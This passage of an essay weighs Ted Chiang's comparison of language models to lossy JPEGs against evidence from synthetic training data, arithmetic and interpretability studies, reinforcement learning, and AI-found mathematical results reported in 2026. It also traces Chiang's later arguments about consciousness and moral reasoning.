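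Keeping the original data only limits the damage, though. Chiang's condition for giving up the analogy was that models produce output as good as their input, and a slower decline doesn't meet it.

### Output that someone has checked

Laboratories rarely train on raw model output. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek had a model write many solutions to problems, threw out those with wrong answers, and trained on the remaining solutions and examples of other kinds, about 600,000 and 200,000 respectively. For Llama 3, Meta had Llama 2 judge the quality of web pages, then trained smaller programs on those judgements to select the training text.

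Filtering a model's output against correct answers adds information. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of eight, identifying the successful attempt takes about three bits, which come from the checker rather than the model. Resaving a JPEG has no equivalent step, because the program can't compare its blocks with the original scene and keep the accurate ones. The selected solutions are better than the model's average output, so the next model can learn from them without inheriting all the mistakes, and training against checkable answers may even add new abilities.

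Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) comes close to a direct test of Chiang's condition. About 40% of the training data for phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, was synthetic, and Microsoft used GPT-4o to write much of it. Phi-4 scored higher than GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions (56% to 51%) and competition mathematics (80% to 75%), whereas a copy of a copy should have been worse at everything. On SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, phi-4 got only 3% right and GPT-4o got 39%. Phi-4's small size probably explains much of that gap, since a model with fewer parameters can store fewer facts, but well-made reasoning exercises also would not have taught it obscure facts such as birthdays.

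Synthetic text can help a model learn facts if the original is still available. For *Kimi K2* (2025), the Chinese company Moonshot tested this with two versions of the same factual text. A model trained ten times on the original wording scored 23.8% on SimpleQA, while one trained once on each of ten rewordings scored 28.9%. Paraphrase, which Chiang treated as a symptom of loss, made the model retain more in this test. Moonshot's method also included checking the rewordings against the source to see whether they kept its meaning.

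A defender of the analogy could reply that checked text isn't purely the model's output, since the checker adds some of its quality. That's fair, but editors and reviewers also check human writing before anyone calls it good. I think laboratories have met Chiang's condition for mathematics and programming, where a computer can often do the checking. For a fact like a composer's birth year, they can meet it only by going back to the page that recorded it.

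## Evidence on understanding: arithmetic, learned algorithms and new mathematics

Chiang's case against understanding rests mainly on GPT-3's failures at arithmetic, from which he inferred that its fluency on other subjects was probably paraphrase. Arithmetic is an odd basis for that inference, since very little of the web consists of sums and a model is barely penalized in training for getting them wrong. But it is very useful as a test because the rules of addition work on numbers of any length, so a program that has only picked up patterns from examples should start to fail as the numbers get longer.

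### Longer numbers

OpenAI's own figures for GPT-3 follow that pattern. For *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues gave the model some solved examples and had it answer a new sum straight away:

| Digits in each number | Addition | Subtraction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 100% | 99% |
| 3 | 80% | 94% |
| 4 | 26% | 27% |
| 5 | 9% | 10% |

Chiang's description of GPT-3 holds up. The model did more than repeat sums from the web. Brown and colleagues searched its training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, and many of its wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1. But it wasn't using the school method with occasional mistakes either. Its three-digit score implies that it got each column right about 93% of the time. At that rate it would have got about 70% of the five-digit sums right, but it got only 9%.

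Part of the difficulty with arithmetic was that the model had to answer at once. The first digit of a sum can depend on the last. For example, 44,444 + 55,555 is 99,999, but adding 1 to either number makes the sum 100,000. A model that writes the leftmost digit first has to work out every carry before it writes anything, and the network does only a fixed amount of computation for each token. If the model writes out its working, it can use each step in the next.

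Gao, Madaan and colleagues compared the options in *PAL* (2022), using Codex, a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on computer code. They gave it primary-school word problems, then the same problems with numbers of up to seven digits:

| Method | Ordinary numbers | Large numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answering at once | 20% | 5% |
| Writing out steps | 66% | just over 20% |
| Writing a program for a computer to run | 72% | 61% |

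Writing out the steps helped much less with large numbers, because the model still did the arithmetic in each step itself. When the model wrote a program instead, a computer ran it and did the arithmetic exactly. Many of the remaining errors fit Chiang's objection that an unreliable program would still control the calculator, but having a computer do the arithmetic prevented most of the loss of accuracy that large numbers caused.

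Models have since become better at arithmetic without a calculator. In September 2024 the computer scientist Yuntian Deng tested two OpenAI models on multiplication, which is harder than addition. GPT-4o struggled with numbers of more than four digits. OpenAI had trained o1 to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, and it did reasonably well with numbers of up to nine digits.

An experiment with a much weaker model suggests that, in arithmetic at least, the unreliability Chiang blamed on the models' architecture has another cause. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), Deng, Choi and Shieber used GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model less than a thousandth the size of GPT-3. They trained it on multiplications with all the working written out, then gradually removed the working until the model gave only the answer. It could then multiply nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy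 without writing any steps, while the same model with ordinary training couldn't multiply numbers longer than four digits. GPT-3's failures are therefore better evidence of what a network learns from web text than of what this type of network can compute.

### What the networks had learned

A network can score highly by storing a table of answers or by learning a rule, so some researchers examine the calculations inside it to find out which it has done. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a very small Transformer on addition that wraps around at 113, as the hours on a clock wrap around at 12, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trained on about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible sums.

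At first it memorized those 3,800 examples and failed on the rest. After thousands more passes through them, it fairly abruptly began getting nearly all the others right.

The method it had arrived at works like a dial with 113 marks. Turn the pointer by *a* marks and then by *b* marks, and it stops at the right answer, wrapping included. The network represented each number as the sine and cosine of an angle and combined the angles with standard identities, such as

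cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.

It then scored every possible answer *c* by adding up terms of the form cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), which are largest when *c* is correct. On a single dial, the marks next to the right answer score almost as well. The network used five values of *k*, like five dials turning at different speeds, and only the right answer scores highest on all five. When Nanda and colleagues removed those five frequencies, the network failed.

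The general method had been forming alongside the memorized table for some time before the scores jumped, and the jump came as the table faded. The training procedure penalised large parameters, so a table of thousands of separate sums incurred a larger penalty than a single rule. This is a small-scale example of Chiang's calculator argument, in which pressure towards a compact description produces the rule. But the network was trained only on this task and went through every example thousands of times, whereas GPT-3 had no such training in addition.

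*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) examines the internal steps a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, used to add 36 and 59. The model used two paths at once. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other worked out only the last digit, which is always 5 when adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

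The estimate is close to what Chiang meant by interpolation, since 35 + 60 would give much the same result. Interpolation can't supply the last digit, which drops from 9 to 0 when the sum goes up by one. The model got that digit from something like the table of single-digit sums that children memorize. It also used the table when the text didn't ask for a sum. For example, the same component was active when the model worked out the year of a journal's 36th volume.

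When asked how it had got 95, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Chiang's account fits that reply very well, because the model had learned from human text how people explain addition. But the explanation had little to do with the model's calculation, which did not follow the schoolbook method or paraphrase any text.

### Training for right answers

In the interview published on 19 January 2025, Chiang told Crockett that models can get better at reproducing online patterns but "don't become capable of actual reasoning". He thought they reasoned no more than a telephone switchboard does. On 20 January, DeepSeek released R1, which owed much of its skill to training that doesn't consist of reproducing online patterns.

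A model can be trained on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several attempts at each problem, the program checks the final answers, and training raises the probability of the tokens in the correct attempts and lowers it for the others. The attempts don't have to match any human wording, and a correct one earns the same reward whether or not anyone has solved the problem that way before.

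DeepSeek tried this on a model trained mainly to predict text, without first showing it any worked solutions. During training, the resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on a demanding American mathematics competition.

Reinforcement learning may add less than it seems to. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after this training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with hundreds of attempts the base models solved at least as many problems. This suggests that the training mostly made models more likely to solve problems they could already solve occasionally. That's awkward for Chiang too, because it means that predicting text had already given the models some ability to solve the problems.

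### Mathematics that no page contained

Unsolved problems are a cleaner test of understanding than competition problems, which have known solutions and resemble many others on the web. In 2026, AI models solved several famous unsolved problems.

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than the number of points. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026), nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The evidence had seemed to favour Erdős, so a summary of what mathematicians had written would have supported the false conjecture.

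The same is true of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which AI refuted in October. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of assigning true or false to each variable so that a set of short logical conditions all hold. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps for *n* variables, and the hypothesis was that every other method would also need exponentially many steps. Many published results assumed it. OpenAI's refutation came with a computer-checked proof. Lance Fortnow, who had compared language models to orange juice in his reply to Chiang, wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) says that an internal Claude model found the core of a faster method with no human input.

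The third result, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, is the easiest to set against Chiang's idea of interpolation. The conjecture dates from 1939 and is about polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. One example takes (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*), and subtracting the square of the second number from the first undoes it.

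The Jacobian determinant measures, roughly, how much a map stretches space near each point. For this example it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that if a polynomial map's determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. Refuting the conjecture required a polynomial map with such a determinant that sends two different points to the same place.

Suppose a program tried to find a counterexample by blending maps it had seen. The map to (*x*, *y* + *x*²) also has determinant 1. Averaging it with the earlier example gives the map to (*x* + *y*²/2, *y* + *x*²/2), but its determinant is 1 − *xy*, which changes from point to point, so the blend doesn't qualify. One slightly wrong coefficient usually ruins a polynomial example, whereas an image can still look fine when an estimated pixel is a little off. Applying known maps one after another does keep the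 determinant constant. But every known map of this kind could be undone, and so could any sequence of them, so this method never reaches a counterexample.

By July 2026, someone had used Anthropic's model Fable to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. It also settles the question for every higher dimension. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that it is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it. Even if every coefficient had to be −1, 0 or 1, there would be more than 10¹⁷¹ ways to choose three polynomials of degree up to seven in three variables. A checker can reject bad candidates but can't propose good ones, so the model must have done much to narrow the search.

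The model may have interpolated between techniques in the literature rather than between formulas, as a defender of the analogy could argue. But mathematicians also build on existing techniques, and if "interpolation" includes finding an object that experts had failed to find for 87 years, calling a result interpolation no longer indicates anything about its quality.

### The case that models only store data

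Some researchers still hold a view close to Chiang's. In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), Olivia Guest, Nancy Abigail Nuñez Hernández and Mark Blokpoel reject the common claim that nobody understands how neural networks work. People designed the networks, chose what they should compute, and know the simple mathematics of each unit, which is much the same as in logistic regression, a standard statistical method. On this view, only the data inside the networks is left to understand. They write that networks, like databases, "exclusively house data" and can provide only correlations.

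Much of this is true, but "compressed data" leaves open how the network compresses it. Take a chess program that scores a position by counting pieces, with three points for a knight and five for a rook. This is very lossy compression, since any two boards with the same pieces get the same score, but the program can also score boards nobody has ever played. A different procedure learned from the same games would make different mistakes. Nanda's network is a real example. It trained on the same 3,800 sums throughout, yet early in training it could answer only those, and later it could answer nearly all 12,769. Since the data stayed the same, explaining the difference requires a description of the algorithm. Understanding one unit also doesn't settle what many can do, since networks with several layers can compute things that a single unit can't.

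Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued more moderately in *Science* in 2025 that large models are less like intelligent agents than a cultural and social technology, which lets people use information that others have accumulated. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is drawing on hundreds or thousands of earlier applicants. In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (Three-Toed Sloth, 2025), Shalizi went further and denied that models are reasoning systems at all. Shalizi explains that they handle new prompts by smoothing, which means treating different-looking contexts as similar. Smoothing also loses some distinctions, which is part of why models are lossy.

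The job letter is a good example of what most people use chatbots for. The joint paper's view is consistent with the mathematical results, because a cultural technology can also contain useful algorithms. The results are harder to reconcile with Shalizi's stronger version, because a library catalogue leads a reader to what other people have written, and nobody had written down a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture.

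The best evidence for the deflationary side comes from tasks where following a rule should work equally well every time. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. A program that replaced each letter according to the rule would do equally well on both. McCoy, Yao and colleagues found in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024) that o1 did much better than earlier models on tasks like this, but was also more accurate when the answer was likely text.

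Irrelevant details cause similar errors. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a test in which several models did dramatically worse after Apple researchers added such details to simple word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are rather small. The answer is 190, because the small kiwis still count. A model that has seen many problems in which "but five of them" leads to a subtraction may subtract five and answer 185.

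Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025) argue in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* that models extrapolate from what they learned in training, guided by the prompt, and that this is more than parroting but less than advanced reasoning. Their account fits the cipher and kiwi examples well, since in both the model has a usable method but makes errors because it favors familiar text. It probably understates what the models of late 2026 can do.

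### Chiang's position in 2026

Chiang returned to the subject in *No, Artificial Intelligence Is Not Conscious*, which Language Log's *Annals of Anthropomorphism* (2026) dates to 3 June 2026. He compares a chatbot to the game of writing sentences by repeatedly accepting a phone's suggested next word. In his view, the user is helping to write a dialogue in which the helpful chatbot is as fictional as a Julius Caesar character would be.

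The comparison is accurate about the output, which comes one token at a time, but misleading if it suggests that the model never looks beyond the next word. 80,000 Hours' *Ted Chiang is wildly overconfident about AI consciousness* cites evidence from poetry. The Anthropic study that traced 36 + 59 also found that, before starting the second line of a couplet, the model had already activated words that might end it, such as "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

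Chiang now concedes more about the practical value of language models. He still says that they will never be as reliable as conventional software, but in *No, Artificial Intelligence Is Not Conscious* (2026) he accepts that they may be good enough to change how people work in some fields. In *Contra Chiang on machine consciousness*, the philosopher Shevlin (2026) thinks that anyone who relied on the JPEG analogy would have been poorly placed to foresee reasoning models or new proofs. That seems right, because a computer restores a JPEG by a fixed procedure, and nothing in the analogy corresponds to a model that works longer on a harder problem and rereads what it has written.

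Chiang has changed what he would accept as evidence. In 2023 he named a result that would make the analogy stop applying. He now says no conversation could persuade him that an AI is conscious, just as no video could persuade him that an astronaut had reached Alpha Centauri. He would first want to see artificial creatures with bodies that could survive as well as a lizard, then cope with new situations as well as a mouse, and so on up to chimpanzees. This standard is reasonable for claims about experience, which are hard to prove through text. It doesn't carry over to mathematics, where a proof's validity doesn't depend on what produced it.

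Chiang still makes the paraphrase argument about ethics. *No, Artificial Intelligence Is Not Conscious* calls moral reasoning "categorically different" because it depends on emotion and on a lifetime of making decisions and living with other people's decisions. A model has no such history, so Chiang argues that it can only rephrase the moral reasoning in its training data. 80,000 Hours objects that this assumes a contested theory of ethics, and that moral rationalists, who base moral judgement on reason, would disagree. The mathematical results can't settle that argument. Computers can check a proof about polynomials, but no program can check whether a moral judgement is correct, so developers can't train models on moral questions the way they did on mathematics.
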